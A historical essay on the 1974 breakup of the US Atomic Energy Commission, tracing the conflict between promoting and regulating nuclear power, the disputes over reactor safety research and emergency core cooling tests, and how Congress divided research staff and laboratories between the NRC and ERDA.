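# The 1974 breakup of the US Atomic Energy Commission and where its technical expertise went

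## The Atomic Energy Commission and its two jobs

The United States Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was the federal agency that built the country's nuclear weapons and developed nuclear power from 1947 until January 1975. From 1954 it also regulated civilian nuclear power, so the same five commissioners encouraged companies to build reactors and decided whether to license those reactors. Congress ended that arrangement with the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, which gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and moved weapons, reactor development and the national laboratories to the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA). ERDA became part of the Department of Energy (DOE) in 1977.

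The split left nearly all the laboratories and their scientists with the agency responsible for developing the technology. The new regulator needed a way to draw on that expertise without losing its independence. Governments that set up bodies to test AI systems face a related choice about how separate to keep those bodies from agencies that promote AI.

### A government monopoly and its laboratories

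Congress created the AEC through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. On 1 January 1947, the agency took over the plants and laboratories of the Manhattan Project, the army programme that had built the atomic bomb (Buck, 1983, *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission*). Under the Act only the government could own fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) or the facilities that made and used it. To oversee the AEC, Congress also set up the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives, and required the agency to keep it "fully and currently informed".

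Most of the AEC's work took place at large sites far from Washington. Some were factories for bomb material. Others were national laboratories, research sites that the government owns and a university or company usually runs under contract. The contractor employs the scientists. At Los Alamos in New Mexico, for example, the University of California ran the weapons laboratory. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) explains that the first commissioners kept this wartime system because the contractors had already recruited the scientists, engineers and technicians, and hiring them all directly would have disrupted the programme. None of the commissioners felt strongly that direct government employment would be better, even in the long run. Keeping the system also let the AEC keep its administrative staff small.

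The system has lasted. According to the DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*, the government sets a laboratory's research objectives and controls safety, security and spending, while the contractor handles the day-to-day work. DOE now oversees 17 national laboratories, most of which are federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), a legal category for privately run organisations that meet a sponsoring agency's long-term research need. The Department of Energy's *Office of Laboratory Policy* argues that contractors attract scientists who would probably not work for a government laboratory, and that DOE can replace a contractor without breaking up the laboratory. DOE is describing its own system here, but the same recruiting argument persuaded the commissioners in 1947. Under this model, the scientists are not civil servants, but their employer depends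 on the promoting agency for its contract.

Weapons, physics and reactor research were done at the same sites partly because they drew on the same science. Bombs and reactors both release energy by splitting the nuclei of heavy atoms, and the first large reactors were built to make plutonium for bombs. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where wartime plants separated uranium for weapons, engineers also built a larger version of Enrico Fermi's first reactor to get design data for the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington. In 1946 young engineers from Westinghouse, General Electric and Allis-Chalmers came to Oak Ridge to work on a reactor that would generate electricity. Oak Ridge later became the country's largest supplier of radioactive isotopes for medicine and industry, and ran the world's largest programme on the genetic effects of radiation.

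By law, the government held all the fissionable material and required a security investigation of everyone who worked for the AEC or its contractors. While those rules lasted, a company had almost nowhere else to learn about reactors.

The sites specialised to some extent. Los Alamos, and later Livermore in California, designed weapons. Argonne, near Chicago, became the main reactor development laboratory at the end of 1947, and the AEC built most of its experimental designs at a remote test site in Idaho. Brookhaven, on Long Island, concentrated on non-military research. But military and civilian work continued to benefit each other. Westinghouse and a naval group under Hyman Rickover developed a submarine reactor cooled by ordinary water under high pressure, and the AEC then had them adapt the design for a plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. The plant was completed in late 1957 and was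 the country's first full-scale nuclear power station. The naval project did much to spread the pressurised-water design through the industry.

### Promotion and regulation in one agency

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress opened atomic energy to private companies, which could now own reactors under licence. According to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), the pressure to do so came mostly from the Cold War, because officials feared that Britain or, worse, the Soviet Union would take the lead in peaceful atomic power and gain the prestige that went with it. Forecasts of energy demand gave no urgent reason for the change. The Act directed the AEC to encourage "widespread participation" in the peaceful uses of atomic energy and, at the same time, to write regulations that would protect the public from radiation. The AEC also kept its weapons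 programme.

Hardly anyone in Congress treated the AEC's two jobs as a conflict. Mazuzan and Walker found little discussion of health and safety in the legislative history and few attempts to define the dangers. The Joint Committee's counsel, George Norris, took the licensing provisions almost word for word from the Federal Communications Act of 1934, and Congress left the safety standards to the AEC. The House and Senate reports on the bill expressed confidence that wider participation in nuclear power "need not bring with it attendant hazards" to the public.

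That confidence had some basis. The AEC's own experimental reactors had a good safety record, and most people who understood reactors worked for the AEC or its contractors. Officials also believed that the industry's growth depended on safety, since one serious accident could destroy it or set it back by years. But they worried about overregulation too. Commissioner Willard Libby warned in 1955 that nuclear power might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

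The difficulty showed within two years. In January 1956 a group of utilities called the Power Reactor Development Company applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it consumes, on Lake Erie within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, told the AEC privately that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The AEC's regulatory staff were more optimistic, because the company had promised tests to answer the panel's questions. While the application was under review, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, let slip to a congressional committee that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. In August the commissioners approved a "conditional" construction permit by three votes to one. Harold Vance, who voted for it, conceded that the commissioners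 would not ordinarily issue a permit before the safety requirements had been met, but said that waiting might delay a very important programme.

The Joint Committee's chairman, Senator Clinton Anderson, had his staff study whether separate agencies should promote and regulate nuclear power. The staff advised against it for the time being, chiefly because a purely regulatory agency would have trouble recruiting qualified people. The first serious proposal to divide the AEC therefore failed, some 17 years before Congress split the agency. Congress instead passed smaller reforms in 1957, which gave the advisory panel a basis in law, made its reports on licence applications public and required a public hearing on every reactor application.

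The AEC later separated its two sides internally, though the commissioners remained in charge of both. In 1961 it transferred the regulatory staff from the general manager, who ran the rest of the agency, to a Director of Regulation who reported directly to the commissioners. In 1963 it moved the regulatory staff from headquarters in Germantown, Maryland, to offices in Bethesda.

Walker and Wellock conclude that the AEC's functions were "in many ways inseparable" yet incompatible within a single agency. They wrote as staff historians at the NRC, which exists because the functions were judged incompatible, but the Lake Erie case supports their conclusion. The regulatory staff examined the safety questions, and the commissioners knew the panel's objections. The majority wanted the reactor built, so they counted on later tests to fill the gap in the evidence.

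### Losing the coolant

In the late 1960s, the most important gap in the evidence concerned cooling. A nuclear plant uses the heat of fission to make steam, which drives a turbine. The fuel sits in long metal rods inside a steel vessel. In the standard American design, the light-water reactor, ordinary water flows between the rods and carries the heat away. Operators can stop the chain reaction quickly by inserting control rods, which absorb the neutrons that keep it going, but the fuel still produces some heat because the fragments left by fission are radioactive.

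This "decay heat" starts at about 5 to 6 per cent of the reactor's full power, according to Wikipedia's *Loss-of-coolant accident*. A plant that delivers 1,000 megawatts of electricity produces roughly 3,000 megawatts of heat, so just after shutdown its fuel would still give off about 150 to 180 megawatts of heat, which must be removed.

In a loss-of-coolant accident, water escapes from the reactor faster than normal systems can replace it, for example because a large pipe breaks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Loss of coolant accident (LOCA)* gives essentially this definition. The fuel heats up and its metal cladding can melt, which releases radioactive material. If nothing restores the cooling, the core can melt and then burn through the vessel. Emergency core cooling systems are designed to prevent this by using separate pumps, tanks, valves and pipes to force water into the core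 when the normal supply fails.

For years the AEC treated the containment building, the thick, often domed structure around the reactor, as the final, independent barrier that would keep the radioactivity inside even if the core melted. Larger plants undermined that assumption. By the late 1960s manufacturers were selling units of 800 to 1,100 megawatts, although operating experience extended only to units of about 200. The bigger cores produced more decay heat, and the manufacturers had not enlarged the containment buildings in proportion. In October 1967 an AEC task force under William Ergen of Oak Ridge reported that a core meltdown was improbable but could breach containment if emergency cooling failed.

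Public safety therefore depended much more on emergency cooling, for which there was very little experimental evidence. The regulatory staff wanted tests, and they soon disagreed with the AEC's reactor developers over the research programme.

### The regulators' share of money, people and laboratories

Meanwhile the regulators were falling behind on their ordinary work. According to Walker and Wellock, the regulatory staff grew by about 50 per cent between 1965 and 1970, while its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 per cent. The caseload per employee therefore more than quadrupled. The average review of a construction permit went from about a year to over 18 months, and utilities complained bitterly.

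The fullest comparison of the AEC's two sides is in *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), the Senate Committee on Government Operations' report recommending the bill to break up the agency. The committee called the regulatory division "weak and undernourished." The shares below are calculated from the report's figures.

| Measure | Regulation | Compared with | Regulation's share |
|---|---|---|---|
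| Budget, fiscal 1969 | $9 million | $239 million for civilian reactor development and regulation together | 3.8% |
| Budget, fiscal 1975 (proposed) | $68 million | $506 million for the same two activities | 13.4% |
| AEC employees, 1974 | 1,400 | 7,439 | 18.8% |
| AEC and contractor employees | 1,400 | about 92,400 | 1.5% |
| Technical facilities | $1.7 million | $9.7 billion | 0.02% |

In 1969, the AEC had nearly $26 for developing civilian reactors for every dollar it had for regulating them. The 1975 proposal cut that to about $6.40. The regulatory budget had grown more than sevenfold, while the development budget had not quite doubled. The number of plants in operation, under construction or planned rose from 104 to 297 over the same years, so regulatory money per plant rose from roughly $87,000 to $229,000, not adjusted for inflation. "Undernourished" describes the regulators of 1969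 better than those of 1974, although the gap between the two budgets widened from $221 million to $370 million.

These budget totals cover only civilian reactors. The AEC programmes that the committee expected ERDA to inherit, including weapons, uranium enrichment and basic research, came to almost $3.8 billion for fiscal 1975, more than 55 times the regulatory budget. But a large development budget did not necessarily produce knowledge about the plants utilities were ordering. In the committee's broader count of fission spending, $473 million of the $724 million requested for 1975 was for a breeder reactor, while the regulators' caseload was mostly light-water plants.

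Almost one in five of the AEC's own employees worked in regulation, but that count leaves out the contractor employees who did most of the agency's technical work. The committee put their number at about 85,000, spread across the AEC's laboratories, factories and other installations. With them included, about one person in 66 worked in regulation. That ratio exaggerates the imbalance in relevant expertise, since many of the 85,000 made weapons or enriched uranium and had no particular knowledge of power-reactor safety. Regulation's true share of the relevant expertise lies somewhere between the two figures. The reactor specialists at places like Argonne, Oak Ridge and Idaho were contractor employees.

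The contrast is sharpest in facilities, at about 5,700 to one. Here too, the larger number includes much that a reactor regulator would never need, such as enrichment plants. The regulators owned a single laboratory in New Brunswick, New Jersey, which the committee listed under safeguards, the work of protecting nuclear material from theft and sabotage. They had no reactor-testing site of their own where they could check whether an emergency cooling system worked. The 54 AEC employees who managed reactor safety research belonged to the development side of the agency, and outside contractors did the research, mostly in AEC-owned facilities.

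## Who controlled reactor safety research before 1974

The AEC's Division of Reactor Development (later "and Technology"), whose main job was to develop new kinds of reactor, also controlled safety research. Milton Shaw, a former aide to Rickover in the naval reactor programme, ran the division from late 1964. He held the research money and directed the contractors who did the work. The regulatory staff had to decide whether emergency cooling would work, but they did not control the experiments that could show whether it would. *The Shaw Effect* (2024), a chapter of Idaho National Laboratory's official history, says the regulators controlled no research budget.

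### How a regulator's question could stall

A regulator who wanted an experiment had to ask Shaw's division to adopt it, rank it above other work, fund it and instruct a laboratory to carry it out. The request could fail at any of these steps.

Complaints about the programme began before Shaw arrived. The fullest account is Walker's *Containing the Atom* (1992), a history sponsored by the NRC. In the early 1960s, members of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) objected that many experiments had little relevance to the reactors companies were building. One member, Theos Thompson, thought the programme was about ten years out of date. The AEC's general manager accepted some of the committee's proposals and said the agency had postponed others because of tight budgets. In 1965 a second advisory panel found a "serious lack of interaction" between the researchers and the regulatory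 staff.

The AEC responded by setting up a steering committee with members from both sides. The committee met 14 times between August and November 1965 but did not rank the projects or decide how much say the regulators should have, and the commissioners did not press it to do so.

Shaw's division could also ignore requests for research. The regulators and the ACRS both wanted a study of reactor designs that could withstand a core meltdown even if emergency cooling failed, but according to Walker, Shaw and his staff ignored their appeals. Peter Morris, who directed reactor licensing, protested that his staff could not always get the information about research costs and schedules that they needed to set priorities.

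Funding was another obstacle. The Bureau of the Budget asked why the AEC should spend more on safety research when it was already licensing reactors as safe. Stephen Hanauer, technical adviser to the director of regulation, similarly said at a meeting on 27 May 1971 that he did not see how the AEC could tell companies that research was necessary if it was not necessary for a licence.

The minutes of that meeting, the ACRS's *Reactor Safety Research Subcommittee Meeting* (1971), record Hanauer saying that the regulators had recently needed to redirect $100,000 of research money. He said Shaw's division had not been fully responsive, although the regulators got the money once the need was plainly absolute. Andrew Pressesky, Shaw's assistant director for nuclear safety, said direct support for the regulatory staff was less than $1 million a year. The AEC was then spending about $23 million a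 year on light-water safety research, so the regulators' direct share was under 5 per cent. Pressesky also said that the division did not feel obliged to maintain a programme that was "sufficient" for the country's safety needs. The joint steering committee had not met for a year.

A regulator could appeal to the commissioners, but they wanted the breeder reactor and supported Shaw's choices. At the May meeting, David Okrent, a physicist on the ACRS, concluded that if the development side could work only on the programmes it thought important, safety research needed another source of funds.

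The division acted on some requests. A member of the regulatory staff told the same meeting that the division had responded well to concerns about thick steel vessels and that small-scale cooling tests were producing results. George Kavanagh, the AEC official to whom Shaw reported, had told Congress in 1967 that some friction was natural because developers always considered a question answered before regulators did. Many research disputes fit that description, but at the AEC the developers also controlled the budget.

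### The LOFT reactor

The most important experiment was the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT) reactor in Idaho. Phillips Petroleum, which ran much of the Idaho test station for the AEC, began the $19.4 million project in 1963. LOFT was to be a working reactor with its own containment building and a heat output of 50 megawatts, roughly one-sixtieth that of a large commercial plant. For the final test, operators planned to break an 18-inch coolant pipe, delay the control rods and withhold emergency water. The core would melt while instruments measured how much radioactive material escaped.

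In 1967 the AEC changed the purpose of the reactor tests. Its experts had accepted that a meltdown might breach containment, so they needed to know whether emergency cooling would prevent one. Under the new plan, researchers would first run tests without nuclear fuel. They would then operate the reactor for at least 20 hours, break a pipe and turn on the emergency cooling. Finally, they would repeat the accident with the emergency water arriving more slowly than designed.

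LOFT's results would also show whether the computer codes used to calculate how coolant and fuel behave in an accident matched a real, though small, reactor. Regulators had to judge commercial plants by these calculations because nobody was going to break a main pipe in one as a test.

The date of the main nuclear test kept moving, as the forecasts that Walker records show.

| When the AEC or its contractor made the forecast | Expected date of the main nuclear test |
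|---|---|
| January 1964 | Winter of 1968 (meltdown) |
| July 1965 | April 1969 (meltdown) |
| 1967 | May to December 1971 (emergency cooling) |
| Early 1970 | Late 1974 (emergency cooling) |

LOFT was delayed for several reasons. Commercial manufacturers switched from stainless steel to zirconium-alloy cladding, so Phillips had to redesign the fuel in 1965. LOFT's new purpose, set in 1967, required another redesign. Shaw then insisted that LOFT meet rigorous quality standards. Phillips objected that a reactor meant to suffer an accident did not need to meet the standards of a commercial plant, and that applying them would cause major delays. Some suppliers would not bid to make one of the pumps. Idaho National Laboratory reports that construction stopped completely from May 1968 to October 1970.

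Shaw blamed Phillips for the delay. The Idaho history calls this unfair and says that Shaw "had authored the delay". Walker attributes it to the redesign, the quality standards and tight budgets, but also to poor management at Phillips, which had failed to recruit enough engineering talent. His account is safer to rely on, because the Idaho history is the laboratory's own, and Idaho National Laboratory's notes show that it relies partly on a journalist who had talked to unhappy Idaho scientists.

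Some of those scientists also believed that Shaw was taking LOFT's money for the breeder. Shaw had a restricted budget, and he chose to cut light-water safety research as a whole to protect the breeder. Annual spending on light-water safety research fell from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971. Over the same period, Shaw raised spending on breeder safety, which reached $5.2 million in fiscal 1969 and $7 million in 1970. LOFT's own allocation rose gradually, but inflation and the quality standards raised its costs too. The cuts more clearly harmed the other light-water experiments, some of which LOFT depended on. The AEC suspended or ended several of them, and the Idaho contractor laid off researchers.

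LOFT did not run its first loss-of-coolant test with a nuclear core until December 1978, by which time the NRC was paying for the programme. The emergency system cooled the core, and the cladding stayed cooler than the codes had predicted and well below the licensing limit. One small reactor could not prove how every large plant would behave, but the result suggested that the calculations were conservative. Regulators had wanted that evidence in the 1960s, and dozens of large plants were already running when they got it.

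### Semiscale and the fuel tests

While LOFT was unfinished, Idaho researchers worked with Semiscale, a much simpler model with pipes, a vessel and a core heated by electricity instead of nuclear fuel. In November and December 1970 they ran four tests of emergency cooling. They heated the core, let the cooling water escape through a simulated pipe break and then injected emergency water.

Hardly any of the emergency cooling water reached the core, because steam pressure in the vessel held it back. About 90 per cent of it flowed out through the same break that had drained the system. The contractor reported in February 1971 that its preliminary analysis showed "little or no cooling by the emergency coolant".

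The Semiscale result did not mean that emergency cooling would fail in a commercial plant. Semiscale's core was nine inches long, against 144 inches in a power reactor. It had a single coolant loop where commercial plants had two to four, so the emergency water had fewer ways to reach the core. It was more troubling that nobody had predicted the result. One of the scientists told a reporter that they were fairly sure a real core could be flooded but could not say how large the safety margin was. At the May 1971 meeting, Morris Rosen of the regulatory staff said that the existing codes could not predict what would happen after a large break in one of the pipes that return cooled water to the reactor.

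Experiments at Oak Ridge also cast doubt on manufacturers' claims about fuel cladding. Overheated cladding can swell and block the channels between the fuel rods. It also reacts with steam and becomes brittle, so it may shatter when cold water hits it. Manufacturers' tests had indicated that the rods would swell by no more than 60 per cent, but the Oak Ridge researchers found that swelling might exceed 100 per cent. The manufacturers also maintained that cladding would survive up to 2,700°F (about 1,480°C), but at Oak Ridge it became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F, or 35 minutes at 1,950°F.

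Harold Price, the director of regulation, asked a task force under Hanauer to work out what the results meant for licensing, the regulators' most urgent question in years. They needed the Idaho laboratory's researchers and equipment to answer it, but Hanauer soon learned from Pressesky that eight of the twelve researchers supporting LOFT there would lose their jobs within months without more money. The laboratory had also taken the Semiscale model apart to build a better one and had no money to assemble it.

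The AEC tried to keep the results quiet while the task force worked. It did not tell the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy until two of the committee's members had heard about the problem on a visit to Idaho. The *Washington Post* published the story on 26 May 1971. The AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, then asked the White House budget office to restore research funds and got $2 million. Kavanagh thought the agency needed another $30 million to $40 million.

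In June the AEC issued interim criteria, which took effect at once. A plant's owner had to show by calculation that the cladding would stay below 2,300°F (1,260°C) after a loss of coolant. Because of the Semiscale results, the calculation had to assume that any emergency water injected while the reactor was still losing coolant would bypass the core. Some plants would have to run at slightly lower power. The tests had made regulation stricter within months. But the AEC acted before its task force had finished, and Walker concludes that it did so mainly for political reasons, to avoid licensing delays and reassure Congress and the public.

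### The emergency cooling hearings

The argument continued despite the interim criteria. In July 1971 the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded two years earlier to oppose the misuse of technology in war, published a report that relied heavily on the Semiscale failures. The group said emergency cooling systems were "likely to fail" and called for a halt to new operating licences. The report contained no new experimental evidence, but it explained the problem in terms journalists could use, and network television covered it.

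Some scientists within the AEC system shared part of the concern. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety work at Oak Ridge, told the AEC that his staff doubted whether a 2,300°F limit on cladding temperature would keep the cladding from becoming brittle in all conditions. In December 1971 the board considering a licence for the Indian Point II plant, near New York, said it did not have enough information about emergency cooling to grant one.

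By then the AEC had ordered a national hearing on the criteria, which ran from 27 January 1972 to 25 July 1973. The participants included the regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, a group of 18 utilities and a coalition of 60 citizens' groups called the Consolidated National Intervenors. The Union of Concerned Scientists served as the coalition's technical arm. *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (Ford and Kendall, 1974), the Union's account of the hearing, notes that AEC employees made up the hearing board. It also describes the hearing as the first public one to allow an investigation of how the AEC made its safety policy.

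Cross-examination, which is unusual in a proceeding to write a general rule, made this possible. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973) counts 122 hearing days by April 1973, with more than 50 devoted to the coalition's questioning of other participants' witnesses. The regulatory staff released internal memoranda and drafts that it could have withheld. It also called five witnesses from Oak Ridge and seven from Aerojet Nuclear, which had taken over the safety work in Idaho, and acknowledged that some of them had at first disagreed with its technical views. Two members of the regulatory staff largely disagreed with the original criteria, and their views went into the record.

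The Union could therefore make its case through the government's own experts and documents, which were much harder to dismiss than an outside critic's opinion. But the board would not hear evidence about the causes or likelihood of a loss of coolant, because the proposed rule assumed one had already happened. The coalition called the board's rulings on scope "prejudicial misconduct". The staff, itself a party to the dispute, replied that the rulings were reasonable and harmed nobody.

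*The History of LOCA Embrittlement Criteria* (Hache and Chung, 2001) traces the new limits in the final rule mainly to experiments by Hobson, a researcher at Oak Ridge. He heated pieces of zirconium-alloy cladding in steam, plunged them into water, cut them into rings and crushed the rings to see whether they bent or broke. In the slow-crushing tests at about 135°C, close to the temperature of the boiling water that would refill a damaged core, the rings lost all their ductility once the brittle surface oxide and the brittle, oxygen-hardened metal beneath it together took up about 44 per cent of the original wall.

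The staff turned Hobson's threshold into a limit that engineers could calculate more easily, which was that no more than 17 per cent of the cladding could react with steam. Under the prescribed equation, a rod would reach that limit before it reached Hobson's threshold, so the new limit was stricter.

In December 1973 the commissioners adopted the 17 per cent limit and lowered the maximum cladding temperature from 2,300°F to 2,200°F (1,204°C). Other experiments, in which researchers simply plunged hot cladding into water, had given more reassuring results. The commissioners declined to base the rule on them because that would assume a detailed knowledge of events inside the core "that we do not believe is justified". Hache and Chung find that later Japanese and French tests supported this caution, as cladding broke more easily when it was held in place, which neighbouring parts might do in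 a real reactor.

Opponents who petitioned the AEC to shut or restrict 20 reactors cited scientists who had criticised the interim criteria as witnesses. The AEC refused, saying that none of those experts supported closing or restricting the reactors and that the law required "reasonable assurance" of safety, not certainty. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in May 1975, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975).

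People whose work depended on Shaw's division could feel that disagreeing was risky. Robert Gillette, a reporter for *Science*, wrote that Idaho scientists felt they had to see him in secret. According to Idaho National Laboratory, they met him on a back street after dark and then went to one scientist's house. His articles, published in September 1972, included "The Roots of Dissent" and "The Years of Delay". Many at the site believed that Shaw and Aerojet's managers were getting rid of dissenters. Budget cuts and two changes of contractor also cost people their jobs, so the layoffs alone do not establish retaliation. But nationally recognised researchers were plainly afraid to be seen talking about their work, and a regulator who relies on such researchers has reason to worry about what they leave out.

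### Shaw's case

Shaw insisted on good engineering because he believed it would prevent accidents. During preparations to start the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho, somebody put too much pressure on a coolant pipe. Replacing the damaged section took a year and cost millions of dollars. The start-up team later found that workers had installed all the drive units for the control cylinders backwards. Shaw feared that similar faults would ruin LOFT's results. He also noted that a nuclear plant had to meet as many as 5,000 engineering standards, but professional bodies had written only about 100 of them specifically for reactors.

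Shaw thought it a waste of money to study a meltdown in detail when reliable back-up systems could prevent one. His division also regarded the light-water reactor as a maturing technology. Pressesky expected design changes to peak soon, after which government spending on light-water safety could fall. When the Semiscale results became public, Shaw said that people had taken "a little bit of data" and made too much of it.

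The argument for quality control holds up well. The Advanced Test Reactor later set performance records. According to *how milton shaw blew nuclear safety* (2010), a hostile blog post, Shaw believed that serious accidents were more likely to grow out of small breakdowns. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, began much as he had warned, with a minor fault and a valve that stuck open, although the post counts it against him.

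Shaw's claim that the technology was mature is harder to defend. Manufacturers were selling plants several times larger than any with a long operating record, and the computer codes had failed to predict the result of a simple experiment. Good workmanship could make a pipe less likely to break, but it could not show whether emergency water would reach the core if one did. In 1975 a study group, whose summary appeared in Physics Today, still recommended a "greatly expanded" programme of safety research. The LOFT tests later supported much of Shaw's confidence in emergency cooling, but he was confident before his division had obtained the evidence it was responsible for gathering.

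Shaw shared these priorities with the commissioners, the Joint Committee and President Nixon, who all wanted the breeder reactor. Barton's *Milton Shaw* quotes a later interview in which Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge and often disagreed with Shaw, said that Shaw had "a single-minded commitment to do what he was told to do". Someone else in Shaw's job might have treated the regulators better, but would have had the same orders.

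### A separate safety division

In the spring of 1973, Dixy Lee Ray, a marine biologist who had become the AEC's chairman that February, took light-water safety research away from Shaw and gave it to a new Division of Reactor Safety Research. She then pressed for a large increase in its funding. The division's director was Herbert Kouts, a Brookhaven physicist who had chaired the ACRS subcommittee on safety research. Safety research no longer had to compete with the breeder inside a single division, but it remained on the development side of the AEC. The regulators had no research programme of their own until Congress transferred the division's 54 research managers to the NRC.

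## How the 1974 Act divided staff, laboratories and legal powers

In October 1974, Congress moved Ray's safety research programme from the AEC's developers to the regulators. The law was at least as much about an energy shortage as about the AEC's dual role as developer and regulator, which helps explain why the developers kept the laboratories.

### How an energy bill came to split the AEC

In early 1971 President Nixon proposed merging seven federal departments into four, including a Department of Natural Resources in charge of energy policy. The idea came from an advisory council led by Roy Ash, a businessman who later became Nixon's budget director. According to the Senate Committee on Government Operations, the new department would have controlled policy and funding for the AEC's research and development, but the AEC would have kept its operations and its identity. The AEC would still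 have both developed and licensed reactors. The committee held hearings on the bill that year but took it no further.

By 1973 energy was central to Nixon's reorganisation plan. On 29 June he announced a five-year, $10 billion energy research programme and asked Congress to create three new bodies. A Department of Energy and Natural Resources would replace the Interior Department. An Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) would combine the AEC's laboratories and development programmes with research on coal and other fuels. A five-member Nuclear Energy Commission would take over the AEC's licensing and regulation.

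That October, Arab oil producers cut off shipments to the United States. In a televised address on 7 November, Nixon asked Congress to deal with ERDA and the nuclear regulator separately from the proposed department, which was controversial and would have delayed them. The House passed its bill, H.R. 11510, on 19 December. The Senate committee approved its own version on 29 May 1974, by ten votes to none, and the full Senate passed it on 15 August, six days after Nixon resigned. A conference committee of members from both houses settled the differences, and Gerald Ford signed the final bill on 11 October.

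Officials justified the bill mainly on energy grounds. The Senate committee began its report by describing how scattered federal energy research was, and called the separation of regulation from promotion an "additional purpose". It noted that oil imports had grown by a third in a year, and it wanted ERDA to make the country capable of energy self-sufficiency as early as 1984. The papers sent to Ford with the bill, in the White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974), have the same emphasis. The budget office's memorandum listed the split second among three purposes and described it as "a reform long sought by many groups". A draft of Ford's signing statement set out eight missions for ERDA and dealt with the NRC in two paragraphs near the end.

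The oil shortage alone does not explain the split, because Nixon could have given the AEC the coal and solar research and left it whole. His proposal for a separate regulator makes more sense as a response to criticism of the AEC for both promoting and regulating nuclear power, which had grown louder during the emergency cooling hearings. The oil crisis added urgency, and the House passed in weeks a reform that the Joint Committee's staff had advised against in 1957.

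Urgency also shaped the terms of the split. Congress was counting on ERDA to develop new energy technology quickly and end the energy shortage, and the agency's main asset was the AEC's scientific workforce. The Senate committee described the AEC's employees as "the greatest concentration of scientific and engineering brainpower in the Federal Government". Any of them assigned to the regulator would be lost to ERDA.

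### Three versions of the research provision

The administration's bill would have removed most of the AEC's work and kept the agency as the regulator, renamed the Nuclear Energy Commission, with the sitting commissioners still in office. The commission could have carried out research or paid others to do it, and ERDA would have had to cooperate, but the commission would have received no research staff. The Senate committee concluded that it would have to rely on ERDA's staff or outside contractors, much as the AEC's regulators already did. The House passed the research provision in essentially this form.

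Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut chaired the Senate subcommittee that handled the bill. Its witnesses in December 1973 included Daniel Ford of the Union of Concerned Scientists. Environmental and citizens' groups told the senators that the new regulator needed adequate powers, and the committee called Ray and other AEC officials back on 13 March 1974 to answer them. That exchange led to the committee's amendments on safety research.

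The committee objected that the regulators were "wholly dependent" on the development side for research staff and facilities. It therefore created an Office of Nuclear Safety Research inside the new commission, with a director equal in rank to the heads of reactor safety and of safeguards. All AEC research staff whose main work was confirming the safety of licensed reactors would move there, unless the Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office, found that ERDA needed them to develop new reactors. The committee expected "the vast majority" of the 54 to go. It intended the office to be free to conduct research as well as manage it, and to be more than a small group that read and commented on ERDA's research.

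The senators had to settle the same question for the Environmental Protection Agency. The administration planned to transfer $105 million of the agency's $112 million budget for pollution-control research to ERDA. Senators Edmund Muskie and Jacob Javits objected that an agency could not enforce pollution limits sensibly without research of its own. Henry Jackson, who chaired the Interior Committee, agreed that the agency should keep a "confirmatory research capability", as long as ERDA could do whatever research it needed on engines and power plants. Muskie cited the proposed nuclear research office as a precedent for keeping regulatory research with the regulator. Under the final Act, the agency lost only its development work on alternative car engines and kept the assessment and monitoring it did for regulation.

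The conference committee applied much the same division to nuclear power. It kept the Senate's research office and its director's rank, renamed it the Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research, and changed the rule for moving staff. The Senate's rule moved everyone in the relevant group unless the budget office found that ERDA needed them. The final Act moved only those the budget office found the NRC needed for "confirmatory assessment", meaning research that checks whether licensed reactors are safe. The conferees' explanation, printed in the White House file, described this as stating the budget director's responsibility in "more positive terms", but in practice the change shifted the burden of showing need from ERDA to the regulator.

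| | House bill, December 1973 | Senate version, August 1974 | Final Act, October 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research power | Commission may conduct or buy research | The same, through a separate office | The same, through a separate office |
| Research staff | No special transfer | All who confirm the safety of licensed reactors, less those ERDA needs | Those the budget office finds the NRC needs for confirmatory assessment |
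| Laboratories | ERDA | ERDA, with access for the regulator | ERDA, with access for the regulator |
| Commissioners' expertise | No requirement | President to consider expertise in nuclear safety, health and environmental science | No requirement |

Congress asked the budget office to judge how many researchers a safety regulator needed. This was an awkward choice because the office's predecessor had questioned the AEC's spending on safety research.

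### Why the conferees narrowed it

Fifteen members of Congress signed the conference report, seven from the House and eight from the Senate. Chet Holifield of California, who had sponsored the House bill, was the first to sign for the House. Ribicoff, Muskie and Javits had argued for the stronger version but accepted the weaker one and signed. The conferees' joint explanatory statement does not attribute the change to any individual. The narrowing brought the Senate's text closer to the House's, and the conferees borrowed their description of the regulator's task from testimony that Ray, the head of the AEC, had given to a House subcommittee in November 1973. She said the regulator should have "an independent capability" to develop and analyse technical information in support of licensing.

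The conferees gave several reasons. They did not want ERDA "raided" for researchers it needed for development, and they told the budget office to consider whether either agency could recruit other qualified people. They also saw no sense in the NRC building a research programme parallel to the large one ERDA would already be running.

They argued that too much research would give the regulator a conflict of interest of its own. They wrote that a regulator should never have to "generate, and then have to defend, basic design data of its own". If NRC engineers worked out a better way of injecting emergency water and a manufacturer adopted it, the NRC would be judging its own invention when the manufacturer applied for a licence. It would then have a stake in the technology, which was the problem Congress was trying to fix at the AEC.

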